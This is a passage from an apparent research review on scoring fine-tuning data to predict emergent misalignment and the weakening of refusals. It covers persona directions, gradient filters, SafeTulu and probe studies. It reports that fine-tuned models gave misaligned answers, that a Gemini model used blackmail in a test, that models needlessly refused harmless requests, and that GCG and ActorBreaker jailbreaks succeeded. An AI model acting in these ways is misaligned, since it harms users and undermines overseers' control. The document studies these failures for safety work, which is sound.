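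Before any training, Nadaf computed the first step that the Adam optimizer would take when training Qwen2.5-14B on a dataset, and estimated how much that step would raise the probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones. Insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly harder than the same code presented as teaching material. The difference was only about 7% of the push they shared, but it was consistent enough to rule out chance.

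The measurement gave wrong results across different kinds of data. The table gives the cosine between the first training step and the direction that favours misaligned answers.

| Data | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Insecure code matched with the wrong requests or otherwise scrambled | 0.0316 |
| Ordinary harmless chat | 0.0233 |
| Insecure code | 0.0192 |
| Random direction | 0.000003 |

A filter based on this score would remove harmless chat before insecure code. The final weight changes of three misaligned models scored even lower than the chat. The small difference in score between insecure code and its teaching version did not appear in the models' behaviour. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the teaching version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

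Subtracting aligned answers from misaligned ones therefore does not guarantee that a gradient score can compare different kinds of datasets. The score may still rank examples of one kind, as it did for the career advice, but a company choosing between chat and code data needs a score that can compare the two.

### When training follows a persona direction

Scoring data by projection assumes that training moves a model along the trait direction. Nadaf found strong evidence that something like this can happen. He ran Qwen2.5-14B on identical answers twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. He computed a small set of persona directions from the differences in activations before any fine-tuning.

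When he removed these directions from the activations throughout training on bad advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without any training, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. However, the model trained without these directions also did not learn to give the bad advice, so the intervention may have blocked that learning and not just its spread to other topics.

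Preventing the weights from changing along the same directions barely changed the misalignment rate, which was 26.6% with the restriction and 26.7% without it. These runs trained fewer of the model's matrices, so they are not exactly comparable to the others. Training can apparently produce the same shift in activations through other weight changes, which is one reason that simply matching gradients to a persona direction may miss dangerous data.

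The training method also affects whether training uses a persona direction. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. Over four seeds, the model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time after LoRA training and 0.3% of the time after full fine-tuning. The next table shows results from a single seed. The rank of a LoRA adapter limits how complex its weight change can be, and a positive cosine means the activations moved towards the misaligned persona.

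| Training method | Misaligned answers | Cosine with persona direction |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | +0.17 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | +0.11 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | +0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.1% | −0.10 |

Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter can't easily learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it uses a bad character that the model already has, while full fine-tuning has room to learn the skill alone. The direction of the movement, toward the persona or away from it, is less certain than the ranking of the two methods. When they measured activations on a different set of texts, LoRA also moved the chat model slightly away from the persona, though never as far as full fine-tuning did.

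The amount of misalignment also depends on the dataset and the model's size. Training on bad medical advice led to misaligned answers about 25% of the time with LoRA and 22% with full fine-tuning. LoRA training on insecure code caused little misalignment in the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5.

A dataset's projection onto a persona vector is the same whether someone later uses LoRA or full fine-tuning. Projection therefore can't predict differences between the two methods, such as the different effects of insecure code in these results.

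It is also uncertain which direction to use. Drake and Eberstadt took their main persona direction from the answers of a misaligned model, which would not exist before training. A persona vector built from the original model in the usual way also caused misalignment when they added it, but its cosine with the main direction was only 0.35 to 0.55. LoRA's weight changes were concentrated on the main direction at 3.7 times the chance level, but on the ordinary persona vector at no more than 1.5 times.

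Directions computed from the bad training texts barely overlapped with the main direction, and none reliably caused misalignment. So training on bad text does not necessarily move the model to where that text lies in activation space.

Part of any measured shift in activations may be unrelated to character. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compared 24 versions of Qwen3-8B, each trained to show a different trait. About half of each version's shift lay along an axis they all shared, and versions with opposite traits did not move in opposite directions. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training also makes a model worse at keeping different characters distinct, a change that no single direction would capture.

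### From a persona direction back to a gradient

Drake and Eberstadt tried a score that combines the two approaches by measuring how quickly the training loss changes as the activations move along the persona direction. This is essentially $v^\top \nabla_h \ell(z)$, which Kowal and colleagues replace with a difference between answers to get projection difference. A large value means that acting like the persona would help or hinder the model in fitting the data. Drake and Eberstadt compared the score with ratings of how openly harmful each dataset is.

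| Dataset | Rated harmfulness | Size of loss slope | Misaligned answers after full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 0.150 | 21.7% |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Extreme sports advice | 66.1 | 0.106 | 6.4% |

The slope puts the four datasets in the right order, unlike the harmfulness ratings. But a random score would have a 1 in 24 chance of doing the same, and these slopes were computed on models after training. In the original model, the slope was −0.52 for insecure code and −0.37 for secure code, so harmless code would have scored fairly high as well. The idea is worth testing on more datasets, with the slopes computed before training.

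### Wrong answers and villainous stories

Of the training data in these experiments, the set used by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues is the closest to benign, because its answers are false but not harmful. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst. Before training, they projected the data onto eight persona vectors. The projections onto dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism all rose with the level of wrongness, so they were a useful warning within each subject.

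A second experiment shows why that warning may be misleading. For each of 12 facts that the model knew, two datasets taught it a false version. One came from a model instructed to assert the falsehood, and the other described a coherent world in which it was true. The coherent version caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Yet the two versions had similar projections on every trait, including evil, so the persona vectors detected that the data were false but did not predict which version would cause more misalignment.

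Text filters did no better. Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset. The best predictor was how strongly the trained model still represented the true fact while asserting the false one, which can't be measured before training. Its correlation with misalignment was 0.96 in the instructed version.

Text can also strongly activate a bad-character direction without reliably making a model misaligned when used for training. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found features in four Llama, Qwen and Gemma models that caused misalignment when increased. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, and found stories about villains and domination. Training on the documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on questions and answers that a language model had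 written from the same content did. A score based only on the character in a text would not capture this difference in form.

### Carrying the results over to refusals

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that an emergently misaligned model can still refuse direct requests for harm. A score that predicts whether a model will praise dictators may therefore not predict whether it will explain how to rob a bank.

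Benign data seem to affect misalignment and refusals in opposite ways. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that a few hundred benign examples restored alignment in an emergently misaligned model. A few hundred can also weaken a safe model's refusals. Misalignment rates were 1% or less after training on good medical advice (Drake and Eberstadt) and below 0.5% after training on sound advice on medicine, law and security (Vetter and colleagues). If Alpaca and Dolly behave the same way, they weaken refusals without making a model noticeably evil, so an evil projection has little change in character to detect.

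There are some signs that bad character and refusal are connected. Vetter and colleagues found that training on bad advice suppressed features related to refusal in all four of their models and strengthened features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation. But they measured activations on open-ended questions and did not test whether the models refused less. Drake and Eberstadt found that training on secure code moved their chat model about twice as far along a refusal direction as training on insecure code did. They didn't count refusals either, but the result suggests that a model's refusal mechanism can shift even when the data don't teach a bad character.

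The gradient results may carry over better, because the method doesn't depend on a particular trait. The target used by Paulo and colleagues could consist of harmful answers and refusals instead of misaligned and aligned advice, and the method would then closely resemble two-sided anchoring. The main obstacle is that their scores ranked data well with gradients from a model that had finished training, whereas anchoring uses the original weights. This strengthens the case for testing anchoring at a later checkpoint, as SQSD does, after a short pilot run on benign data.

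## Filtering whole post-training datasets

The datasets that turn a base model into an assistant are far larger than Alpaca or Dolly, and mix mathematics, code, chat logs and examples of refusals. Scoring each example therefore has to take little compute. Only a small share of the examples may be harmful, and removing too many of the others makes the assistant worse, so a test of the filter has to measure the model's capabilities as well as its refusals.

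### Compressing a million gradients

Reddy and colleagues scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a widely used post-training dataset, in 61 minutes on eight H100 GPUs. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, uses gradients from only the last four blocks (repeated groups of layers) of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, and compresses each gradient heavily.

For one weight matrix, every token contributes the product of two vectors to the gradient: the activation that enters the matrix, and the loss gradient that comes back to its output. SimpleLoRIF multiplies both by fixed random matrices to shrink them to 32 numbers each, so the gradient for the whole example becomes a 32 by 32 matrix. It then approximates that matrix by the product of just two vectors, $u$ and $v$, which takes 64 numbers to store instead of 1,024. The similarity of two examples is

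$$s(z,z') = \sum_\ell \left(u_\ell(z)\cdot u_\ell(z')\right)\left(v_\ell(z)\cdot v_\ell(z')\right)$$

where $\ell$ runs over the weight matrices. As in the single-matrix model, one factor compares inputs (the $v$ vectors) and the other compares the changes needed (the $u$ vectors). If these inner products are 0.5 and 0.6, the matrix adds 0.3 to the score, and if either is zero it adds nothing.

Reddy and colleagues chose the last four blocks because computing gradients there takes little compute. They checked the choice on mathematics by testing whether a test problem's similarity to the training problems predicted that the model would newly solve it. Four blocks gave a modest AUC of 0.684, two gave 0.65, and six or eight added little. The best blocks for mathematics may not be the best for refusals. In ordinary models, Qi, Wu and colleagues found many of the safety-critical parameters in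 the middle layers, which this method skips.

Reddy and colleagues built SafeTulu by filtering Tulu 3. They grouped 43,469 unsafe answers from SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, into clusters, scored each Tulu 3 example against its nearest cluster, and removed the highest-scored 20%.

### How much safer SafeTulu makes a model

They then trained four models on SafeTulu and on several alternatives, with three seeds each. Every filter removed 20% of the data. The table gives the ASR in per cent under GCG, an attack that adds a string of characters, optimised over 500 steps, to each harmful request.

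| Model | No filter | Random | Judge model | Two-sided anchoring | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 46.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 35.3 | 30.3 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 49.0 | 41.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 7.0 |

SafeTulu did best for all four models. Its lead over anchoring was two to three times the standard error for each, so the whole pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. The gains were smaller against ActorBreaker, an attack that builds up to the harmful request through a conversation of innocent-looking questions. There the ASR fell by 3 to 7 points, and it was still 37.7% for Llama-3.1-8B.

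The filtered models refused harmless requests that sound suspicious about as often as models trained on all of Tulu 3, so they didn't become safer by refusing everything. Their scores for mathematics, coding, medicine and general knowledge also stayed close to those of the unfiltered models, while anchoring cut Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on school arithmetic from 33.4% to 23.5%.

These results measure only resistance to attack, because Reddy and colleagues report no ASR for harmful requests made directly. A model can refuse every plain request and still comply when the request includes an optimised string of characters. Three of the four models are very small, and the fourth was already hard to break with GCG.

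The experiment also may not measure safety erosion. Reddy and colleagues don't state whether they started from base models or chat models. They include "Instruct" in the names of other chat models but not these, which suggests that these are base models. A base model has few refusals to lose, and Tulu 3 contains its own safety examples, so the test may show how well a model learns to refuse rather than how well it keeps existing refusals. The paper doesn't report the ASR before training, which would help settle this.

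The comparison with the judge model is less informative than it looks. The judge, Qwen3-8B, scored each example with a whole number from 0 to 5, with ties broken at random. It removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of the examples in each of seven quite different parts of Tulu 3, from tables to mathematics. Reddy and colleagues see this as a sign that the judge reacts only to surface content. A simpler explanation is that nearly all these examples had the same score, so the removals among them were random. If so, the judge flagged only about 5% of Tulu 3, and three quarters of the examples it removed were chosen at random.

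The results for different amounts of filtering fit this explanation. The figures are ASRs for Llama-3.2-1B under GCG, with standard errors of up to 2.5 points.

| Share removed | Judge model | Gradient filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| 5% | 36.3 | 35.0 |
| 10% | 35.0 | 33.7 |
| 20% | 39.0 | 30.3 |
| 40% | 43.0 | 39.0 |

The two filters perform almost equally at 5% and 10%. The gradient filter is clearly better only at 20%, the share used in the main comparison, and its benefit is gone at 40%.

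Most of the team works at DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, so an independent replication would be especially useful. They have released SafeTulu with a tool for changing the share of data removed, which makes replication fairly easy.

### What the gradient filter removes

SimpleLoRIF compares training examples only with harmful answers. In earlier experiments, He and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Wu, Qi and colleagues all found that such one-sided scores did worse than scores that also use refusals. Some of the one-sided scores made models less safe. SafeTulu may have the same problem, and the removal rates show signs of it.

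| Part of Tulu 3 | Removed by gradient filter | Removed by judge |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix (safety) | 41.0% | 44.3% |
| WildJailbreak (safety) | 39.4% | 32.8% |
| No Robots (human-written answers) | 31.9% | 20.2% |
| GSM8K-style arithmetic | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| WildChat (user conversations) | 18.7% | 28.2% |
| NuminaMath (harder mathematics) | 7.9% | 15.4% |

The filter removed about 40% of the two safety collections, twice its average rate. For example, it removed a one-line refusal to help with illegal pornography but kept a longer reply that refused a request about dogfighting and suggested a legal way to spend time with dogs. Losing so many safety examples may be why filtering stops helping at 40%, though nobody has tested this by keeping all the refusals and filtering the rest.

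The one-sided score still beat the two-sided anchoring baseline, though it is unclear why. The baseline subtracts each example's similarity to SafeRLHF's safe answers, which are not necessarily refusals. It also compares each example with one average harmful gradient instead of many clusters. Either difference could have weakened it.

Within individual collections, the filter tended to remove direct answers and keep more elaborate ones. It removed simple requests to write a Python function 1.74 times as often as other examples from the same source, and attempts at mathematics that ended in a Python error message 1.71 times as often. Reddy and colleagues say direct answers may teach a model to comply immediately, but they call these patterns suggestive and did not train on these kinds of examples separately. Length explains only part of the difference, because the removed examples were clearly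 shorter in just 6 of the 11 largest collections.

The rate for school arithmetic data is close to the 20% average. These data barely affect most models but weaken OLMo-2-13B's refusals, and a score from a small Qwen model does not mark them as especially risky.

### Keeping the least evil conversations

Kowal and colleagues also tried the evil direction on the English part of OASST1, a more realistic dataset of conversations written by volunteers. Roughly 2% to 3% of the conversations are toxic. They trained Qwen2-7B-Base on the conversations that each method ranked as least evil, then scored both how well the model followed instructions and how evil it was, each from 0 to 100.

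| Training data | Following instructions | Evil score |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 38 | 0.5 |
| All conversations | 67 | 2.3 |
| 5% with the lowest raw projection | 67 | 0.8 |

Raw projection, which takes the least compute, did best overall. A model trained on the twentieth of the data selected this way followed instructions as well as one trained on all of it, and was nearly as harmless as the base model. Subtracting the model's own answer may help less here than with a chat model, because a base model often doesn't answer the question.

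However, the improvement is only 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, and the evil score rose with the amount of training data. A model trained on a random 5% of the data would probably also have scored below 2.3, so that would be the fairer comparison. Ranking by the evil direction may have done little more than exclude the toxic conversations, which an ordinary toxicity filter could do. Since the model had no safety training, the experiment can't show whether the evil direction can be used to find data that weaken refusals.

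### Preference data that reward compliance

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, comes closer to a test on refusals, and it uses a dataset in which nobody had planted bad data. It studies the preference training of OLMo-2-7B. In preference training, each example contains an accepted and a rejected answer to the same request, and the model learns to make the accepted answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Developers usually do this after ordinary fine-tuning on single answers.

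Before preference training, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterwards it still refused, unless the request included a formatting instruction. With "no more than 50 words" added, it complied 95% of the time.

To find the cause, Goodfire collected 150 harmful requests that showed this pattern. For each one they took the activations of the new, compliant answer minus those of the old refusal, and averaged the differences to get a direction $v$. They scored each training pair by

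$$\cos\left(v,\; h(u,a^{\text{accepted}}) - h(u,a^{\text{rejected}})\right)$$

This is close to projection difference, but it uses the rejected answer in place of the model's own. It suits preference training well because that training compares the same two answers.

In the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complied with a request for something crude or explicit and the rejected one refused. The harm therefore came from visibly questionable examples, unlike the recipes and arithmetic in benign data. Such pairs could occur because GPT-4o graded answers from a pool of 20 models, and the highest-graded answer became the accepted one.

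Goodfire retrained the model after changing the 378,000 pairs in three ways:

- Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs cut the rate of harmful answers by 63%.
- Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs cut it by 78%, with a small loss in arithmetic.
- Removing all pairs with answers from the four worst models in the pool cut it by 84%.

They also ranked the pairs with LESS, the gradient method from Xia and colleagues, and with a judge model. LESS used the same 150 requests as its target, so the comparison between gradients and activations is unusually fair. The activation score did best when they removed 30,000 pairs, but LESS and the judge did better than it when they removed the smallest number they tried. Removing pairs did not noticeably affect the model's arithmetic or instruction-following, but the model refused slightly more harmless requests.

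Scoring the dataset cost about \$30 with activations, \$320 with gradients and \$500 with the judge. These figures exclude the cost of finding the 150 requests. For each of 8,000 candidate requests, Goodfire had GPT-5-mini score 100 answers in each of four conditions (two versions of the model, each with and without the formatting instruction), or 3.2 million answers in total. At the judge's price per answer, that would cost around \$2,000. The activation method and LESS both need these requests, but the judge doesn't, so it may be the cheapest choice for a single investigation.

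Computing the direction requires answers from the model after preference training, so the method can't predict whether that training will make the model less safe. It can explain why a model became less safe and help to repair it.

A second study from the same company, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), does make predictions in advance. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, which people can often interpret. They grouped related features and measured which groups were more active in the accepted answers than in the rejected ones. Training should strengthen the features that are more active in the accepted answers.

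They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Dolci, a preference dataset from the research institute Ai2. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much the feature groups changed, and 58% for particular kinds of request, some of which made up only 0.1% of the data. One prediction was that Dolci would teach the model to comply with unsafe requests, and the model's safety score did fall after training. According to Ai2 (2026), the affected requests include some that present dangerous instructions as part of a story.

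This is good evidence that activations can predict a loss of refusals. But Bhalla and colleagues measured the feature changes on requests from Dolci, so the test requests resembled the training data, and projections tend to do well then. Preference data also make the task easier, because each pair shows what the training will reward and what it will discourage, while Alpaca's examples have no rejected answers.

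### When removing examples changes little

Removing examples may not help, even if they are the right ones. In a 2026 post, Rosser and Lee tried to remove seven behaviours that OLMo-3-7B learns during post-training. These included using bold type, leaning liberal on political questions and telling users that their feelings are valid. They trained the model on 25,000 examples, ranked the examples by their likely effect on each behaviour, removed the top 10% or 25%, and trained it again.

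The training examples were ranked in four ways: by a direction in the activations built from answers with and without the behaviour, by the shift in activations during training, by influence functions, and by a judge model. For most behaviours, none of these rankings did better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples told users that their feelings or concerns were valid, yet removing 10% of the data didn't make the model say this any less. Deleting the bold type from the training answers didn't reduce the share of the model's own answers that used it.

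On a dataset that was half risky financial advice and half harmless chat, most of the rankings were accurate enough to be useful for filtering out the advice. Each filter in the table removed 6,000 of the 12,000 examples.

| Filter | Share of bad advice removed | Misaligned answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Influence functions | 70.8% | 12.2% |
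| Shift in activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Trait direction | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Judge model | 97.3% | 0.0% |

Filtering with influence functions removed slightly more of the bad advice than filtering by the shift in activations, but left twice as much misalignment. The judge did best, as one might expect when the bad examples are easy to recognise.

Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had learned most of the seven behaviours before this training, as parts of an assistant character, and that training on almost any assistant data would bring out the whole character. In support of this, training on coding problems alone also made the model lean liberal and present both sides of an argument.

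Refusal was the main exception. Coding problems alone did not teach the model to refuse, and removing the examples ranked highest for refusal made it refuse less. Rankings by the trait direction and the judge worked best. Adding the highest-ranked examples to the coding data brought refusals back.

This exception is relevant to safety erosion, but Rosser and Lee found the examples that teach refusals, whereas a safety filter has to find the ones that weaken them. Refusals may depend on a small, recognisable part of the data even if the examples that weaken them are spread throughout it. When a developer filters a whole post-training dataset, protecting the examples that teach refusals could matter as much as removing risky ones, so SafeTulu's heavy loss of examples from the safety collections is a concern.

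Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) reports a similar failure in Gemini 3 Flash. After training on answers from a larger Gemini model, Flash often doubted that the year was 2026, and it used blackmail in a contrived test. Removing the 7% of prompts whose answers mentioned dates barely affected the doubts, and removing the 5% that involved role-play barely affected the blackmail. Both behaviours largely disappeared when the researchers kept those prompts but replaced the Gemini answers with other models' answers.

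Removing an example only takes away its influence, and similar examples can make up for the loss. Replacing its answer also teaches the model something different. This fits Goodfire's result that swapping answers worked better than removing pairs, and Fraser and colleagues' finding that a model's own answers to the same questions did much less damage. A company could therefore use a risk score to choose which answers to rewrite, keeping the questions, instead of which examples to discard.

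Google DeepMind adds that methods for tracing behaviour to training data suit behaviours that depend on a few examples. They work poorly when any sufficiently large part of the data would produce the same behaviour. Benign fine-tuning may weaken refusals partly in this second way, which would help explain why even the best filter in Zhang and colleagues' tests on Dolly left so much of the damage in place.

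## What changes inside models whose refusals weaken

A projection can predict damage only if fine-tuning moves the model along the direction that the score uses. Researchers have compared models' activations and weights before, during and after benign fine-tuning to find out which directions the models move along. Most of this evidence is correlational, so it shows what changes alongside refusals, but not whether that change weakens them or which training examples are responsible. It can still count against directions along which a model moves little, since these are unlikely to explain the loss of refusals.

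### Just before the answer begins

A fine-tuned model might answer a harmful request because its activations no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it might answer even though they still do. Cao and colleagues tested which was happening with linear probes, simple classifiers that score an activation from harmless to harmful. They fitted one probe to each layer of each original model, using 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests, and applied the probes unchanged to all 138 fine-tuned versions.

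They measured activations at the last token of the request and at the last token before the answer. A few formatting tokens, which mark the start of the assistant's turn, lie between the two. At each point they calculated the separation

$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma}$$

where each $\mu$ is a group's average probe score and $\sigma$ is the spread within the groups. If harmful requests average 4, harmless ones average −4 and the spread is 1, the separation is 8. If fine-tuning lowers the harmful average to −1, the separation falls to 3, or 0.38 of its former size.

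Fine-tuning barely changed the separation at the end of the request. Every fine-tuned model had 0.97 to 1.13 times its original separation there, even a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, the median was 0.38 times the original for models whose refusals had weakened and 0.87 for models whose refusals had held. Across all 138 models, those whose compliance rose more kept less separation at this point, with a rank correlation of −0.87.

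Harmful requests moved towards the harmless ones, which did not move. On a scale where harmless requests average 0 and harmful ones average 1 in the original model, the bank-robbery request fell from 1.02 to 0.52 when Llama-3.1-8B was trained on Alpaca, but stayed at 1.01 when it was trained on GSM8K. In OLMo-2-13B, the only model whose refusals GSM8K weakened, training on GSM8K left only 0.20 to 0.23 of the separation between harmful and harmless requests, the least of any LoRA run. The separation therefore shrank where refusals weakened, regardless of the type of dataset.

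Cao and colleagues repeated the measurement in several ways. The table gives the median share of the original separation that remained.

| Measurement | End of request, refusals weakened | End of request, refusals held | Before answer, refusals weakened | Before answer, refusals held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Probe refitted to each fine-tuned model | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
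| Requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Probe for the length of the request | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The refitted probe recovers part of the lost separation, so part of the change is a shift in the direction itself. With a fixed projection, that shift would look like a loss of information. The length probe, which is unrelated to harm, also gets worse at the token just before the answer, so fine-tuning disturbs that token in general. On requests from other sources, some separation disappears even at the end of the request. The near-perfect result at that position partly reflects how different the original harmful and harmless collections were.

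The probe also seems to measure different things at the two points. Just before the answer, it flagged 47% to 83% of harmless requests written to look harmful, compared with 1% to 6% at the end of the request. Before the answer, it probably measures how likely the model is to refuse. This makes the correlation of −0.87 less surprising. The model computes the first token of its answer at this point, so a weaker signal there may be the weaker refusal itself, measured one step earlier.

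In runs that ended with weakened refusals, median separation had already fallen to 0.50 after 200 training examples, close to its final 0.45, when less than half of the rise in compliance had taken place. This order is consistent with the loss of separation causing the rise in compliance, but it doesn't establish that, because the models always chose their most probable token and the signal could therefore weaken considerably before any answer changed. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim.

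### Compliance moves more than harmfulness

Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in the June paper *DataShield*. They compared Llama-3-8B's activations at the last input token of harmful requests before and after benign fine-tuning. From the middle layers onwards, the projection onto the compliance direction rose considerably, while the projection onto a direction that separates harmless from harmful requests stayed close to zero.

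This analysis covers one model and includes no fine-tuned version that still refused, so it can't show that the shift is specific to weakened refusals. Cao and colleagues compared models with weakened refusals to fine-tuned models that still refused. The weakened models kept 0.43 of the separation along a refusal direction computed just before the answer, while the others kept 0.88. Both groups kept all of the separation along a harmfulness direction computed at the end of the request. A score for safety erosion should therefore measure compliance or refusal, not how harmful a text seems.

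*When Safety Routing Breaks* tests for causes by copying activations between models. Its main example is a model that received extra safety training and then lost many of its refusals after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples. Copying the safe version's final-layer activation into the fine-tuned model at the point where the answer begins restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal tokens over compliant ones. This figure is less informative than it looks, because the model only converts the activation into logits after the final layer, so copying the activation more or less copies the choice of first token.

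Finding the earliest layer where copying works is a more useful test. The effect grew with depth and was largest at the final layer. But in Cao and colleagues' probes, models with weakened refusals began to differ from the others between 30% and 69% of the way through the network. The change may therefore begin in earlier layers and reach its full effect at the final one.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* also reports that the curvature of the loss on refusals increased by a factor of 11.2 in one weight matrix of the last layer, compared with 1.2 for the loss on science questions. This increase could be partly a result of weaker refusals rather than their cause, because the curvature is calculated from the gradients of the loss on refusals, which are small when a model is almost certain to refuse and grow as it becomes less certain. The finding is therefore not clear evidence for gradient scores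 that use late layers.

The recovery experiments are more convincing. After training on 100 benign examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring the attack success rate back to zero. Starting the answer with "I'm sorry" reduced the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version of Llama-3.1-8B, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in a version with less additional safety training. If so little restores refusals, benign fine-tuning probably hasn't erased what they depend on. It seems mainly to change how answers begin, which is also what the gradient scores based on opening tokens measure.

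### Little sign of a more evil model

Bad data can shift a model's persona, but there is only weak evidence that benign data do so. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and other models on mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity, then used questionnaires to measure Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy.

During ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K, persona trait scores mostly stayed within the margin of error until training reached 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, then rose clearly. Scores on tests of truthfulness, sycophancy and toxicity remained largely stable. Refusals can weaken much sooner. In Cao and colleagues' runs, 200 examples were enough to raise compliance by a median of 9 points, and 200 average Alpaca answers contain only about 28,000 tokens. This comparison is rough because the datasets differ, but it gives no reason to think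 that trait scores rise before refusals weaken.

Vennemeyer and colleagues also compared ordinary fine-tuning with five other training objectives, two of which prevented almost all persona drift. One of these, ORPO, adds a comparison between safe and unsafe answers, and the other penalises the model for departing from its original predictions. Averaged over all amounts of GSM8K training, ORPO had the lowest attack success rate of the six objectives (6.8%) and the penalty had the highest (11.5%), so a stable persona does not guarantee resistance to jailbreaks.

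Vennemeyer and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from inoculation prompting, in which some training prompts openly ask for a bad behaviour so that the model learns to show it only on request. They report that this made models harder to jailbreak but did not reduce persona drift. Their GSM8K averages don't support the jailbreak claim, since the attack success rate was 10.1% with inoculation and 8.5% without it. The benefit may appear only in longer runs.

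In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 correct answers to medical questions as a control for training on bad advice. The table gives the percentage of responses that Kaplan's classifier counted as aligned.

| Behaviour | Before | After correct medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Declines to expand its own resources or role | 95.6 | 96.6 |
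| Accepts being stopped or modified | 91.4 | 88.5 |
| Refuses harmful requests | 87.1 | 78.6 |

Refusals changed most, as one would expect if benign data affect compliance rather than character. But the test used only 35 harmful requests, and the drop in refusals is within the noise.

The model also reasoned before answering, which can hide drift. In the same study, reasoning hid most of the effect of bad medical advice. With reasoning switched off, correct advice still had little or no detectable effect on the first two behaviours. The same was true of Llama-3.1-8B, which doesn't reason before it answers. However, the tests could have missed a change of less than about 6 to 11 points, and neither behaviour is quite the same as evil or sycophancy.

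These studies measured what models wrote. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) measured activations along seven trait directions and found that harmless training can also shift them substantially. Four models were trained either on dangerous advice about extreme sports or on harmless answers to the same prompts. The harmless answers moved activations 72% as far as the dangerous ones in the Llama model and 65% as far in the Qwen model. Yet harmless training led to misaligned answers at most 0.46% of the time, compared with 7.4% to 26.4% for dangerous training.

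Benign data can therefore move a model far in trait space without giving it a bad character, so a score based on the size of that movement would raise many false alarms about misalignment. The comparison did not measure refusals, so it is unknown whether the movement predicts weaker ones. The best evidence for a sycophancy direction is the same team's finding, reported by Kaplan, that long fine-tuning on benign instructions weakened models' resistance to sycophancy. That finding doesn't connect the change in sycophancy to refusals.

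### Training against a refusal

Some benign examples may weaken refusals because the model would have refused them before fine-tuning. Safety-trained models sometimes decline harmless requests that sound dangerous. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, argue that training on a helpful answer to such a request can teach the model to comply where it would generally have refused, and that this carries over to harmful requests.

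The gradient at the first token of the answer may explain this. With respect to the logits, it is $p - q$, the model's token probabilities minus the target probabilities. Training on a helpful answer therefore lowers the logit of a refusal's opening token in proportion to the probability the model gives that token. If the probability is 0.9, the push is proportional to 0.9. If it is 0.01, as it might be for an ordinary recipe request, the push is 90 times smaller.

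Wang, Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on sets of 100 examples that shared the same harmless answers but differed in how often the model initially refused the requests. After training, the model's average harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5 was 1.07 for the set where it had refused 6% of requests and 2.03 for the set where it had refused 88%. These are single runs, but the two sets with refusal rates in between followed the same trend. Refusals do not always weaken in this way, since a model can learn a narrow exception for the training requests and keep refusing harmful ones.

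On this account, projection difference along a compliance direction should work well, because it subtracts the projection of the model's own answer from that of the training answer. The difference is large when the model's answer is a refusal and the training answer is helpful. Raw projection doesn't account for the refusal, and neither does any other score computed only from the training text. Projection along an evil direction may also miss such examples, because a needless refusal and a helpful answer can be equally free of malice.

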